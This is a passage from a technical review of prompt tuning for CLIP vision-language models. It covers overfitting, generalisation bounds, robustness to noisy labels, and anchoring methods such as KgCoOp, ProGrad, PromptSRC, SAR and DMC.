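A prompt of only a few thousand numbers can still overfit, because parameter count is a poor guide to overfitting. *Enhancing Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Orthogonality Learning and Self-Regularization* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,048 trainable parameters for CoOp, 3.6 million for MaPLe and 43 million for its own method, OrthSR, which rotates some of CLIP's weight matrices. Accuracy on novel classes rises with parameter count, from 63.22 per cent for CoOp to 75.14 for MaPLe and 76.55 for OrthSR. The methods differ in much besides size, and OrthSR also uses an anchor and trains for only five epochs, but even without the anchor it scored 75.09. Within a single method, more parameters can still hurt, as they did when Zhou and colleagues lengthened CoOp's prompt to 60 vectors.

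### What the parameter count leaves out

A parameter count doesn't measure how each parameter affects the output. A standard example is the classifier sign(sin(ax)), which has one parameter, a, but can produce any labelling of any number of suitably placed points x with the right value of a. A continuous parameter can encode unlimited detail if the function applied to it is flexible enough. In CoOp, that function is a twelve-layer text encoder.

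The prompt is also small only in comparison with CLIP. With ViT-B/16, each class vector has 512 coordinates, so ten class vectors have 5,120 in total, fewer than the 8,192 parameters in a 16-vector prompt. The frozen encoder restricts which class vectors the prompt can produce, but the parameter count does not measure that restriction. Because all classes share the prompt, fitting one training image also changes the class vectors of novel classes.

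*Revisiting Prompt Pretraining of Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared two prompt designs with the same number of parameters on ImageNet-21K, a dataset with about 21,000 classes. In a transformer's attention step, each token supplies a query, a key and a value. One design used a single learned vector for all three, and the other learned a separate vector for each. Training accuracy was 26.0 per cent with the shared vector and 29.3 per cent with separate vectors.

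On this large dataset, the usual problem was underfitting. With a simpler prompt that adds vectors only at the input, accuracy levelled off at about four images per class. So a small prompt can have too little capacity to fit 21,000 classes but enough to overfit the 80 training images in EuroSAT's base-to-novel test.

### Prompts made of words

Prompts made of real tokens are easier to analyse because the possible prompts can be counted. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies a greedy search that builds a separate prompt for each class, one token at a time. At each step, the search tries every token in CLIP's vocabulary and keeps the one with the lowest training error.

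A uniform-convergence bound limits the gap between training error and true error for all possible prompts simultaneously. Take one prompt chosen before seeing the data. With n independent training images, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). With K classes, L tokens per class and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, there are |V|^(LK) possible sets of prompts. The probability that any of them is misleading by more than t is therefore at most |V|^(LK) exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small δ and solving for t gives

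R ≤ r + √[(LK ln|V| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

where R is the true error, r is the training error, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 10 classes, 5 tokens per class and 49,408 possible tokens, LK ln|V| is about 540. With δ = 0.01, the numerator is 545. For 50,000 images, the gap is at most √(545/100,000), or 0.07. For 200 images, the limit is √(545/400), or 1.17. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, meaning useless, because no error rate can exceed 1.

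The failure at 200 images occurs because there are more sets of prompts (about 10²³⁵) than ways to label the images with ten classes (10²⁰⁰). Counting alone therefore cannot rule out that every labelling, however wrong, has a set of prompts that fits it. With 50,000 images there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings, and the prompts can fit only a tiny fraction of them.

The formula applies even to CoOp, because a computer stores each number with finite precision. A prompt of 8,192 numbers at 32 bits each has 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ possible settings, and with 160 images the bound on the gap is about 24.

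Akinwande and colleagues also tested overfitting directly by flipping a growing share of the training labels at random. Ordinary deep networks can fit random labels almost perfectly. With greedy prompts of five tokens, training and test accuracy fell together on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small images), and results on three other datasets were similar. The search did not find prompts that fit the wrong labels, but a greedy search examines only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so such prompts may still exist, particularly for small training sets.

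### A language model as the prior

The counting bound treats "a photo of a" and a string of random tokens as equally plausible. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count with a prior P, a probability distribution over prompts fixed before training, and a posterior Q, the distribution that training produces. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)],

where R(Q) and r(Q) are the average true and training errors of prompts drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over those draws, and it grows as the posterior moves away from the prior.

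If training ends with a single discrete prompt, Q puts all its probability there and the divergence is −ln P(prompt). Akinwande and colleagues used the language model LLaMA-7B as P, so the divergence is small when LLaMA-7B assigns the prompt a high probability. On CIFAR-10 with a large CLIP model, greedy prompts had a training error of 2.3 per cent and a test error of 2.8. The uniform-convergence bound was 12.8 per cent and the PAC-Bayes bound 6.3. The uniform-convergence bound matches prompts of ten tokens per class, for which the counting formula gives about 1,080. Working backwards from the PAC-Bayes bound gives a divergence of about 140. For handwritten ImageNet prompts, the PAC-Bayes bound was 31.9 per cent and the test error 25.6.

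These guarantees hold only if CLIP's image encoder was not trained on the images used to choose the prompts. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check this, because OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training data.

They then repeated the comparison with only 20 images per class, and added a linear probe, which is an ordinary linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features:

| Dataset and classifier | Training error | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound |
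|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, greedy prompts | 0.020 | 0.138 | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | 0.000 | 0.038 | 2.591 |
| CIFAR-100, greedy prompts | 0.156 | 0.367 | 0.637 |
| CIFAR-100, linear probe | 0.000 | 0.198 | 3.715 |

The greedy prompts have much better bounds but much worse test errors. On CIFAR-10, even the gap between training and test error, which the bound is meant to limit, is larger for the prompts (11.8 points) than for the probe (3.8 points). A tighter bound therefore doesn't necessarily mean a lower error, and may only mean that the mathematics suits one kind of classifier better. Bounds seem more useful for choosing among prompts from the same search, where Akinwande and colleagues found that the prompt with the best bound usually had the best test performance. The same caution applies to other theoretical comparisons of training methods, such as a published proposition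 about two kinds of dropout.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tightened the bound for small samples by giving the language model a description of the task before using it to compute each prompt's probability. They searched for prompts that make Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech, using up to 160 labelled examples. The tightest bound on test error was 0.468, only slightly better than random guessing on a yes-or-no task. It was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 0.112. A prior fitted to earlier successful prompts gave a looser bound, 0.695, and a slightly lower test error, 0.104. When they optimised only for training accuracy, they got a long, elaborate prompt with the lowest training error (0.087) but a test error of 0.141, so prompts made of ordinary words can overfit too.

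### Adding noise to a continuous prompt

A language model cannot serve as the prior for CoOp because CoOp's vectors do not correspond to words. A continuous prior gives any single prompt a probability of zero, so if Q is just the learned prompt, the divergence is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Adding random noise to the learned prompt avoids this by making Q a distribution spread around it.

Suppose P is a Gaussian centred on the initial prompt v₀, and Q a Gaussian centred on the learned prompt v, both with standard deviation s in every coordinate. A draw from Q has the form u = v + sε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Then

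ln(Q(u)/P(u)) = (‖u − v₀‖² − ‖u − v‖²) / (2s²) = (‖v − v₀‖² + 2s ε·(v − v₀)) / (2s²).

The term containing ε averages to zero, which leaves

KL(Q‖P) = ‖v − v₀‖² / (2s²).

Akinwande and colleagues used Gaussians of this kind to compute the bound for their linear probe. The formula depends on how far training moved the prompt relative to the width of the noise, and the number of parameters does not appear in it.

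Take a prompt that has moved a distance of 1 (an invented figure). With s = 0.1 the divergence is 1/0.02 = 50, and with s = 0.5 it is 1/0.5 = 2. For 160 training images, such as 16 images from each of ten classes, and δ = 0.01, ln(n/δ) + 2 is 11.7. The gap is then at most

- √(61.7/319) = 0.44 with s = 0.1
- √(13.7/319) = 0.21 with s = 0.5

A prompt that never moved would still have a bound of 0.19, so the wider noise removes nearly all of the cost of training.

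Wider noise also raises the training error, because r(Q) is the average error of the noisy prompts. In this example, the wider noise gives the better overall bound only if it adds less than 23 points to that error, and it could easily add more. In 8,192 dimensions, noise with s = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √8192, or about 45, compared with a learned movement of 1. Even with s = 0.1 the length is about 9. The parameter count therefore still affects the bound through the training error, because more coordinates mean more total noise in the text encoder's input.

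This is the theoretical case for training with noise. A prompt that works only at one exact point requires narrow noise, which makes the divergence large. If nearby prompts work nearly as well, wider noise can reduce the divergence with little loss of accuracy. Training with noise favours prompts whose neighbours work well, and variational methods also learn the distribution Q itself. Strictly, though, the guarantee applies to prompts drawn at random from Q, whereas users normally want to keep the prompt at its centre. The width s must also be fixed in advance, or the bound must include a correction for searching over several values.

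### Anchors in the bounds, and novel classes

Some papers justify anchors with bounds based on Rademacher complexity. This quantity measures how well a family of functions can match pure noise. One assigns each of N training examples a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, finds the function in the family that agrees best with the signs, and averages over many random assignments:

𝓡_N = E[ max over f of (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

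Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit random signs assigned to the training examples, so it is a mathematical version of the random-label test. A family that can match any signs has high complexity, and its training results are therefore weak evidence about how it will perform on new data.

Chen and colleagues add a penalty of weight λ that pulls the prompted model's predictions towards those of a larger frozen CLIP model. They prove that the gap between true and training loss is at most

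M √(2 ln(1/δ)/N) + B_λ 𝓡_N,

where M is the largest loss on any example and B_λ shrinks towards zero as λ grows. OrthSR comes with a similar theorem, in which the second term is proportional to 1/(λ^(2α) √N) for some positive α. Both theorems say, in effect, that a strong enough anchor leaves little room to fit noise. But an infinitely strong anchor would also leave no room to learn the task. As with noise, the bound on the gap improves while the training error may rise, and neither theorem identifies the weight at which the sum is smallest.

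A more serious limitation for prompt tuning is that all the bounds for image classifiers described here assume that the training and test images come independently from the same distribution over a fixed set of classes. They therefore cover new images of the base classes but not novel classes. Two prompts that have moved the same distance from the starting prompt and agree on every base-class image have identical bounds, yet one might classify novel classes as well as zero-shot CLIP and the other 11 points worse. Even a very tight bound is compatible with CoOp's drop in accuracy on novel classes.

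A guarantee for novel classes would need an assumption about how they relate to the base classes. If we assumed the classes were random draws from a larger population, the relevant sample size would be the number of base classes, which is only five for EuroSAT. Staying near the initial prompt may well help with novel classes in practice, but that would be because the initial prompt already works well for them in CLIP, which these bounds do not imply.

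### How much a prompt can memorise

Recent theoretical work concerns what a frozen transformer can memorise through its prompt. Earlier proofs showed that continuous prompts can make suitably constructed transformers approximate any function that does not change too steeply. These constructions are far from practical. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that one would need a prompt of more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorise two short input-output pairs.

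Meyer and colleagues proved limits that hold for any transformer. The number of input-output pairs it can reliably learn through a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. If the size of the token vectors is also bounded, that number has a fixed maximum, however long the prompt is. These limits don't rule out overfitting in few-shot tuning, because the training sets are small and memorising in this theory means reproducing an entire output sequence. A classifier fits a training image as soon as the right class has the highest similarity, which is far less demanding. The theorems therefore do not give a number of shots at which CoOp becomes safe from overfitting.

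Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that suitable transformers can memorise any finite dataset with continuous prompts, but that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers with discrete prompts of reasonable length. They also proved that finding the best discrete prompt is NP-hard, so a practical search may fail to fit random labels even when some prompt would fit them.

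Their generalisation bound, which uses Rademacher complexity, applies to a language model with one prompt of at most L tokens for all queries. With a vocabulary of T tokens and N examples, the gap between accuracy on the examples and true accuracy is at most

[√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))] / √N.

For five tokens from a vocabulary of CLIP's size and δ = 0.01, this bound requires about 50,000 examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. The older counting formula requires about 2,900 for a single prompt of that length. Akinwande and colleagues published a generalisation result for prompting three years before Yu and colleagues, who describe theirs as the first to their knowledge.

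The new part is a matching lower bound. For some transformer and some task, a 64-token prompt trained on 160 examples will have a gap of at least 0.9 with 90 per cent probability. In the worst case, the number of examples must therefore grow in proportion to the prompt's length to keep the gap small. The transformer in the proof is constructed to produce this gap, so the result does not show that CLIP behaves this badly.

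### Training with wrong labels

How much learned prompts memorise in practice is an empirical question, and wrong labels offer a way to measure it. If a label is random, a classifier can usually fit it only by memorising something about that particular image. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, trained several classifiers on 16 images per class with a ResNet-50 image encoder, replaced a share of the labels with random wrong ones, and tested on correctly labelled images. Accuracy on two of their datasets was as follows:

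| What training changes | OxfordPets, no wrong labels | OxfordPets, half wrong | UCF101, no wrong labels | UCF101, half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class vectors directly, starting from CLIP's | 81.47 | 44.21 | 71.87 | 38.01 |
| The whole text encoder | 84.38 | 41.21 | 73.74 | 37.88 |
| The vectors for the class names | 85.04 | 53.15 | 72.73 | 44.55 |
| A shared prompt, as in CoOp | 87.89 | 73.13 | 73.12 | 60.93 |

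The shared prompt lost far less accuracy than the alternatives, probably because it cannot move one class vector towards a mislabelled image without moving all the others. When Wu and colleagues let training change the class names as well, most of the advantage disappeared, even though the text encoder stayed frozen. They also compared the gradients from 64 mislabelled and 64 correctly labelled images during training. Relative to the correctly labelled images, the mislabelled ones influenced the prompt less than they influenced a linear probe.

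The result also held when the errors were less random. Wu and colleagues replaced each wrong label with the incorrect class to which zero-shot CLIP gave the highest score, which is closer to the mistakes people and models make. With half the labels wrong, prompt tuning's accuracy on OxfordPets fell further, to 66.55%, but a linear probe reached only 41.39%.

Although the learned prompt resisted wrong labels better than a linear probe, it was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on five of the eight datasets when half the labels were wrong. On OxfordPets, zero-shot CLIP scored 85.77, 12.64 points more than the prompt.

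Later work suggests that the robustness also depends on stopping training early enough. Wu and colleagues trained for 50 epochs. Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained CoOp for 200 epochs in *NLPrompt*, also with ResNet-50, 16 vectors and 16 shots. With half the labels wrong, its accuracy was 47.03% on OxfordPets, about the same as the 46.42% Wu and colleagues reported for a linear probe. On UCF101 it was 49.73%, below the probe's 54.05%. But on Flowers102 and Caltech101, the two sets of CoOp results differ by less than two points, so the effect of longer training, if that is the cause, varies by dataset.

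Part of the problem is the cross-entropy loss, whose slope is −1/p when the model gives the stated label a probability of p. A small change in p therefore changes the loss about 100 times as much when p is 0.01 as when p is close to 1. Mislabelled images often have a low p, so they can have a large effect on training. Pan and colleagues instead used the mean absolute error, which equals 2(1 − p) for a single correct label and has the same slope everywhere. In a separate experiment on Flowers102 with ViT-B/16, this raised accuracy from 79.36% to 85.20% when half the labels were wrong, but lowered it from 92.71% to 88.47% when a tenth were wrong.

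NLPrompt uses CLIP's text features to guess which labels are wrong, then applies absolute error to those images and cross-entropy to the rest. On OxfordPets with half the labels wrong, it reached 84.87% accuracy, about the same as zero-shot CLIP.

On EuroSAT, Pan and colleagues also tested methods newer than CoOp. With an eighth of the labels wrong, MaPLe scored 83.27 and PromptSRC, which adds anchors to prompts in both encoders, scored 90.61. With half wrong, they scored 55.40 and 72.27, so PromptSRC's lead grew from about 7 points to about 17. This is one dataset, and the two methods differ in more than the anchors, but one would expect the lead to grow if anchors limit how much wrong labels can change a prompt.

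## Keeping the learned prompt close to the frozen model

Zero-shot CLIP beats CoOp on novel classes, so an obvious remedy is to keep the learned prompt close to CLIP. The main methods that do this use neither dropout nor a distribution over prompts, and their scores are the baseline for random methods. Anchoring gives an average HM of 77.00 with CoOp's four text vectors and 79.97 with learned prompts in both encoders.

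### A penalty on distance

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, compared CoOp's class vectors with those from handwritten prompts on eleven datasets. The further apart the two sets were, the more accuracy CoOp lost on novel classes. The texture dataset, DTD, had the greatest distance and the greatest loss, about a fifth of CLIP's accuracy.

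A correlation over eleven datasets doesn't show that distance causes the loss, because a dataset that suits CLIP badly could produce both. Their method, KgCoOp, tests the idea by reducing the distance directly. It minimises

L = L_ce + λ (1/K) Σₖ ‖wₖ − wₖ*‖²,

where L_ce is CoOp's cross-entropy, K is the number of base classes, wₖ is the class vector from the learned prompt and wₖ* the one from the handwritten prompt. Yao and colleagues set λ to 8. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos(wₖ, wₖ*)), so this is the same kind of penalty as NFL's, applied to the base classes instead of to extra names. The handwritten vectors never change, so KgCoOp computes them once and trains as fast as CoOp.

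With sixteen shots, KgCoOp averaged 80.73 on base classes and 73.60 on novel ones, for an HM of 77.00. In the same comparison, CoOp scored 82.63, 67.99 and 74.60, the milder figures that Cui and colleagues later listed. The anchor therefore raised novel-class accuracy by 5.61 points and lowered base-class accuracy by 1.90. On novel classes, KgCoOp beat zero-shot CLIP on seven of the eleven datasets, but its average was 0.62 points lower because it fell 4.91 points short on textures and about three on flowers and aircraft.

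The anchor holds the class vectors very tightly. On ImageNet, Yao and colleagues measured a mean squared distance of 0.18 without the penalty and 0.006 with λ = 8, which for unit vectors correspond to angles of about 25 and 4 degrees. A movement of 4 degrees is still enough to change predictions, for better or worse, and can add 11 points to CLIP's base accuracy. A vector that moves by √0.006, or 0.077, can change its cosine similarity with an image by up to 0.077, and at CLIP's usual temperature even a change of 0.01 matters. Tightening the anchor further, to λ = 10, lowered the average HM slightly, to 76.79.

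When labels are scarce, the anchor can also help on the trained classes. With four shots and all classes in training, KgCoOp averaged 74.48 and CoOp 73.59. But with sixteen shots, lower accuracy on base classes mostly offsets the gain on novel ones. Adding the penalty to CoCoOp raised novel accuracy from 71.69 to 74.75 and lowered base accuracy from 80.47 to 77.96, so the HM rose by only half a point.

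### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

KgCoOp's penalty pulls on the prompt at every step, even when the labelled images would move it in a direction that leaves CLIP's predictions intact. ProGrad, which Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, intervenes only when the two conflict. At each step it computes two gradients with respect to the prompt:

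- G_d, the gradient of the cross-entropy on the labelled images
- G_g, the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between zero-shot CLIP's predictions for those images and the learned prompt's

The update then uses

G = G_d, if G_d · G_g ≥ 0,

G = G_d − λ (G_d · G_g / ‖G_g‖²) G_g, otherwise.

If the inner product is negative, a step to reduce the cross-entropy would push the predictions away from CLIP's. With λ = 1, the second line removes exactly the part of the gradient that would push them away.

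Suppose the prompt consisted of only two numbers, with G_d = (4, 1) and G_g = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −4 + 2 = −2, so they conflict. Since ‖G_g‖² = 5,

G = (4, 1) + (2/5)(−1, 2) = (3.6, 1.8).

The inner product of G with G_g is −3.6 + 3.6 = 0. If we ignore the curvature of the two losses, an ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the cross-entropy by about 1.7 and raise the divergence from CLIP by about 0.2. ProGrad's step at the same rate would lower the cross-entropy by about 1.62 and leave the divergence unchanged.

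Here the correction reduces progress on the training loss by 5 per cent. In general, the fraction lost is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.95, the correction would remove 90 per cent of the progress.

ProGrad limits each step but never pulls the prompt back toward the handwritten one. If the prompt starts as the handwritten phrase, the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the first step is unconstrained. Later steps can also add up to a large movement, because each has a finite length and uses only one batch of base-class images. This probably explains why ProGrad preserves accuracy on novel classes less well than KgCoOp does. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, ProGrad scored 82.48 on base classes, almost the same as CoOp, but only 70.75 on novel ones (HM 76.16). Adding KgCoOp's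 penalty to ProGrad raised novel accuracy to 74.72 but lowered base accuracy to 78.64.

On the trained classes, ProGrad's projection did better than a penalty built from the same divergence. Zhu and colleagues tried five weights for the penalty, using ResNet-50 and eleven datasets. With one shot, CoOp averaged 59.46% accuracy, the best of the five penalties 61.52% and ProGrad 62.61%. With sixteen shots, all five penalties scored below CoOp's 73.49%, by 0.1 points at the lightest weight and 8 at the heaviest, while ProGrad reached 74.28%. A fixed penalty keeps pulling towards CLIP's predictions even when there are enough labels to correct them, whereas ProGrad allows any update that does not conflict with the gradient of the divergence.

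Like NFL, both approaches inherit CLIP's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP had also misclassified a large share of the images that ProGrad got wrong and CoOp got right. Accuracy rose when they replaced CLIP's predictions with those of a prompt trained on the full dataset, which no few-shot user would have. Anchoring is therefore limited partly by the quality of the model used as the anchor.

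Zhu and colleagues also derive an error bound for ProGrad. It has terms half the size of those in CoOp's bound, plus a term that grows with the difference between the task's images and CLIP's training data.

### Anchors in both encoders

KgCoOp needs to anchor only the text features, because CoOp does not change the image features. PromptSRC, which Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023) presented in *Self-regulating Prompts*, learns prompts for both encoders and so has to constrain both. It places four learned vectors in each of the first nine layers of each encoder, about 46,000 numbers in total. This is a small fraction of MaPLe's total, because PromptSRC does not compute the image prompts from the text prompts.

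Write f and g for the frozen model's image and text features, and f_p and g_p for the features with learned prompts. The loss is

L = L_ce + 10 ‖f_p − f‖₁ + 25 ‖g_p − g‖₁ + D,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all coordinates, and D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without learned prompts. The weights 10 and 25 are the same for every dataset.

PromptSRC has two further parts. A class has many training images but only one name, so a single handwritten phrase gives the text features a narrow target. For the first part, Khattak and colleagues average the frozen features of 60 handwritten templates for each class. They use this average only as the training target and classify test images with the learned prompt.

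The other part is an average over the training run. If P_t is the prompt after epoch t, the final prompt is

P = Σₜ wₜ P_t,

with weights wₜ that add up to one and follow a bell curve over the epochs. Prompts from the middle of training count most. Those from the first epochs have barely learned the task, and those from the last epochs are the most specialised. The method keeps a running sum, so it stores only one extra copy of the prompt.

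PromptSRC averaged 84.26 on base classes and 76.10 on novel ones, for an HM of 79.97. Khattak and colleagues added its parts one at a time to a version with the same prompts and no regularisation:

| Version | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in both encoders, no regularisation | 84.21 | 71.79 | 77.51 |
| With feature and prediction anchors | 84.21 | 75.38 | 79.55 |
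| With averaging over epochs as well | 84.16 | 75.69 | 79.70 |
| With 60 templates as well | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |

The anchors account for 3.59 of the 4.31 points gained on novel classes. Their exact form makes little difference to the HM. With anchors on the features alone, the HM was 79.43 using the absolute difference, 79.33 using the squared difference and 79.17 using cosine similarity. Adding the prediction term to the absolute-difference version raised the HM by only 0.12.

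The bell curve matters even less. With equal weights for all epochs, novel accuracy was 76.47, slightly higher than with the bell curve, and the HM was 79.83. The bell curve did improve base accuracy, by 0.76 points.

Unlike KgCoOp's penalty, these anchors do not reduce accuracy on base classes. This may be because prompts in nine layers of both encoders have many more ways to fit the labelled images while keeping the encoders' outputs near CLIP's. The unregularised version already had higher base accuracy than CoOp.

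PromptSRC's accuracy on novel classes averaged 1.88 points above zero-shot CLIP's, and it was higher on ten of the eleven datasets. Nearly half of that average gain comes from satellite images, where PromptSRC led by 9.85 points. Its lead was less than 0.1 points on Caltech101, OxfordPets and StanfordCars. After training on ImageNet, PromptSRC averaged 65.81% on the ten other datasets, below MaPLe's 66.30% and only 0.7 points above the zero-shot figure that Cui and colleagues list. It did better on the four ImageNet variants, averaging 60.65%, against 60.27% for MaPLe and 57.18% for CLIP. The anchors seem to prevent most of the damage that training does, but give the prompt little that helps on unrelated datasets.

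### What a class-by-class anchor ignores

KgCoOp penalises the movement of each class vector separately, but predictions depend on how the classes' scores compare. Suppose all class vectors move by the same small displacement d. If we ignore the rescaling to unit length, every class's score for an image f changes by f·d. The softmax cancels this shared change, so predictions stay the same, yet the penalty is ‖d‖² per class. Now suppose one class vector moves by d and the vector of a similar class moves by −d. The penalty for these two classes is the same as before, but the gap between their scores changes by 2f·d, so the classifier may start to confuse them.

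Jung and Lee (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge*, found this kind of confusion in CoOp. After training on half the EuroSAT classes, CoOp placed the vector for "river" nearer to "forest" than to "sea or lake", and "sea or lake" unusually near to "highway or road". The similarities made sense with the handwritten prompt.

Their method, SAR, preserves the similarities instead of the vectors. For each class i, it turns the similarities to the other classes into a probability distribution:

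Pᵢⱼ = exp(cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) / τ) / Σₘ exp(cos(wᵢ, wₘ) / τ),

where the sum runs over every class except i. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution from the learned prompt and the one from handwritten prompts, averaged over classes. With τ = 0.01, a class that is closer by 0.03 gets about 20 times the probability, so the penalty mainly preserves which classes are each other's nearest neighbours.

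SAR doesn't limit itself to base classes. For each dataset, Jung and Lee asked ChatGPT-4o for 200 further class names that resemble the base classes, and included them in the penalty. At every training step, SAR compares each class with a new random sample of 64 others, which adds some noise to the training. They built SAR up on CoOp as follows, averaged over eleven datasets:

| Version | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | HM |
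|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 82.35 | 66.61 | 73.65 |
| With the similarity penalty | 82.46 | 71.91 | 76.82 |
| With several handwritten templates as well | 82.82 | 73.39 | 77.82 |
| With random sampling of classes as well | 82.79 | 73.75 | 78.01 |

SAR's novel accuracy is about the same as KgCoOp's, but its base accuracy is two points higher. This would be expected if class-by-class anchors restrict harmless movements as well as harmful ones. However, SAR also uses the extra names and several templates, and Jung and Lee adjusted λ for some datasets, which could also explain the difference. The random sampling contributed 0.19 to the HM, a small part of the total.

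Preserving only the similarities among text vectors does not stop the vectors from all rotating together, which would leave those similarities unchanged but alter their similarities to images. In SAR, only the cross-entropy loss on the labelled images prevents this.

Jung and Lee describe two related methods, TPR and LOBG. TPR maximises the correlation between the learned and original tables of pairwise similarities. Because a correlation ignores the overall level and spread of the values, TPR preserves the pattern of similarities but not their size. It also uses text descriptions of the novel classes during training, an advantage that CoOp and KgCoOp lack. LOBG instead preserves the angles among neighbouring image features.

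### MERGETUNE and the conflict between two losses

All the anchors so far train one set of prompts on a sum of losses. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, which introduced the two-prompt method DMC, identifies this as the bottleneck, and tests it on MERGETUNE, another method from 2026. MERGETUNE takes a prompt that has finished training, such as CoOp's, and trains it further. Let F₀ be the text features of that finished prompt, F those of the prompt in training and F* those of the handwritten prompt. The loss is

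L_ce(F) + λ R(F, F*) + β E[ L_ce(F₀ + α(F − F₀)) ],

where R is one minus the average cosine similarity between matching class vectors, and E averages over random values of α between 0 and 1. (MERGETUNE rescales the mixed vectors to length one.) The third term keeps the classification loss low at every point on the line from the old features to the new ones, a property called linear mode connectivity.

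The DMC experiments measured the gradients of L_ce and R after MERGETUNE had converged, on four datasets with two starting prompts each. The cosine between the gradients was negative in all eight cases:

| Dataset | Starting from CoOp | Starting from KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | −0.955 | −0.923 |
| Caltech101 | −0.716 | −0.289 |
| Food101 | −0.776 | −0.528 |
| OxfordPets | −0.211 | −0.580 |

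A lemma in the paper explains why. If training on L_ce + λR stops at a point where the gradient of the sum is zero, then

∇L_ce = −λ∇R.

The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so, to first order, no small change to the prompt can reduce both losses. If neither gradient is zero, neither loss is at its minimum.

This is correct, but it would hold for any two losses trained to convergence on one set of parameters, so the eight negative cosines are close to what the lemma guarantees. An exact stationary point of the two-term loss would give −1, and values nearer zero reflect incomplete convergence and MERGETUNE's third term. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found in 2022 that the angle between the cross-entropy gradient and the gradient of the divergence from CLIP settled near 90 degrees during ordinary CoOp training, as it would for unrelated directions. The angle became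 obtuse only when ProGrad constrained the updates.

The lemma also concerns losses, not accuracies. R measures closeness to CLIP on the base-class names, which is only a stand-in for accuracy on novel classes, and a different anchor could lead to a compromise with better accuracy on both base and novel classes. The DMC paper acknowledges that the lemma does not show that two prompts would do better. Its simplified model has a single number θ and two losses, (θ − a)² and (θ − b)². Training θ on a weighted sum of the losses gives a point between a and b. Training a separate number on each loss gives a and b, but mixing them gives the same points between a and b. Any advantage of two prompts must therefore come from the shape of the loss in many dimensions, and only experiments can establish it.

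### Seven changes to a single prompt

If sharing one prompt causes the problem, better losses for that prompt should not help much. The DMC experiments tested seven changes to MERGETUNE on Caltech101 and Flowers102. The table lists how much the best setting of each raised or lowered HM relative to an anchor of weight 8. Two of the rows use Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the predictions are to each value.

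| Change | Caltech101 | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|
| Retuning the anchor's weight only | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| Weighting the anchor by Fisher information | +0.21 | +0.22 |
| Penalising changes to the prompt, weighted by Fisher information | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Matching CLIP's predictions along the path from its features | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Matching CLIP's predictions at the learned prompt | +0.40 | −2.37 |
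| Changing the anchor's weight during training | −0.64 | −1.46 |
| Matching CLIP's predictions across two altered copies of an image | −0.04 | +0.36 |
| Choosing a separate mixing weight for each test image | +0.12 | −0.72 |

None of the seven clearly beat retuning the weight on both datasets. Most of the differences between methods are too small to rank them, because each figure comes from a single random seed, and in the main experiments MERGETUNE's HM varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.26 on Caltech101 and 0.57 on Flowers102. The comparison also leaves out satellite images, aircraft and cars, where the two-prompt method later gained most.

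The table does not fit well with another argument in the same paper, that a good regulariser should be unaffected by reordering the base classes. The Fisher-weighted anchor breaks this rule but gained about 0.2 points on both datasets, while matching CLIP's predictions at the learned prompt obeys it but lost 2.37 points on flowers. The paper's proposition that breaking the rule lowers novel accuracy by at least a certain amount depends on four idealised assumptions, including that a prompt that obeys the rule uses all its capacity for novel classes.

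### Two prompts in place of one

The proposed remedy, DMC, gives each loss its own prompt:

1. Start two copies of the finished CoOp or KgCoOp prompt, one for specialisation and one for generalisation.
2. Train the specialisation prompt on the cross-entropy, plus a light anchor (weight 0.5) that matches CLIP's predictions across two altered copies of each image.
3. Train the generalisation prompt on R, with weight 8.
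4. At every step, mix the two sets of text features in a random proportion and train both prompts to reduce the cross-entropy of the mixture, with weight 4.
5. At test time, use one fixed mixture, with 20 per cent of the way from the generalisation features to the specialisation features.

The fourth step is needed because prompts that lie between two separately trained prompts may not give a usable classifier. With this step, the generalisation prompt still receives a cross-entropy gradient, so DMC only reduces the conflict.

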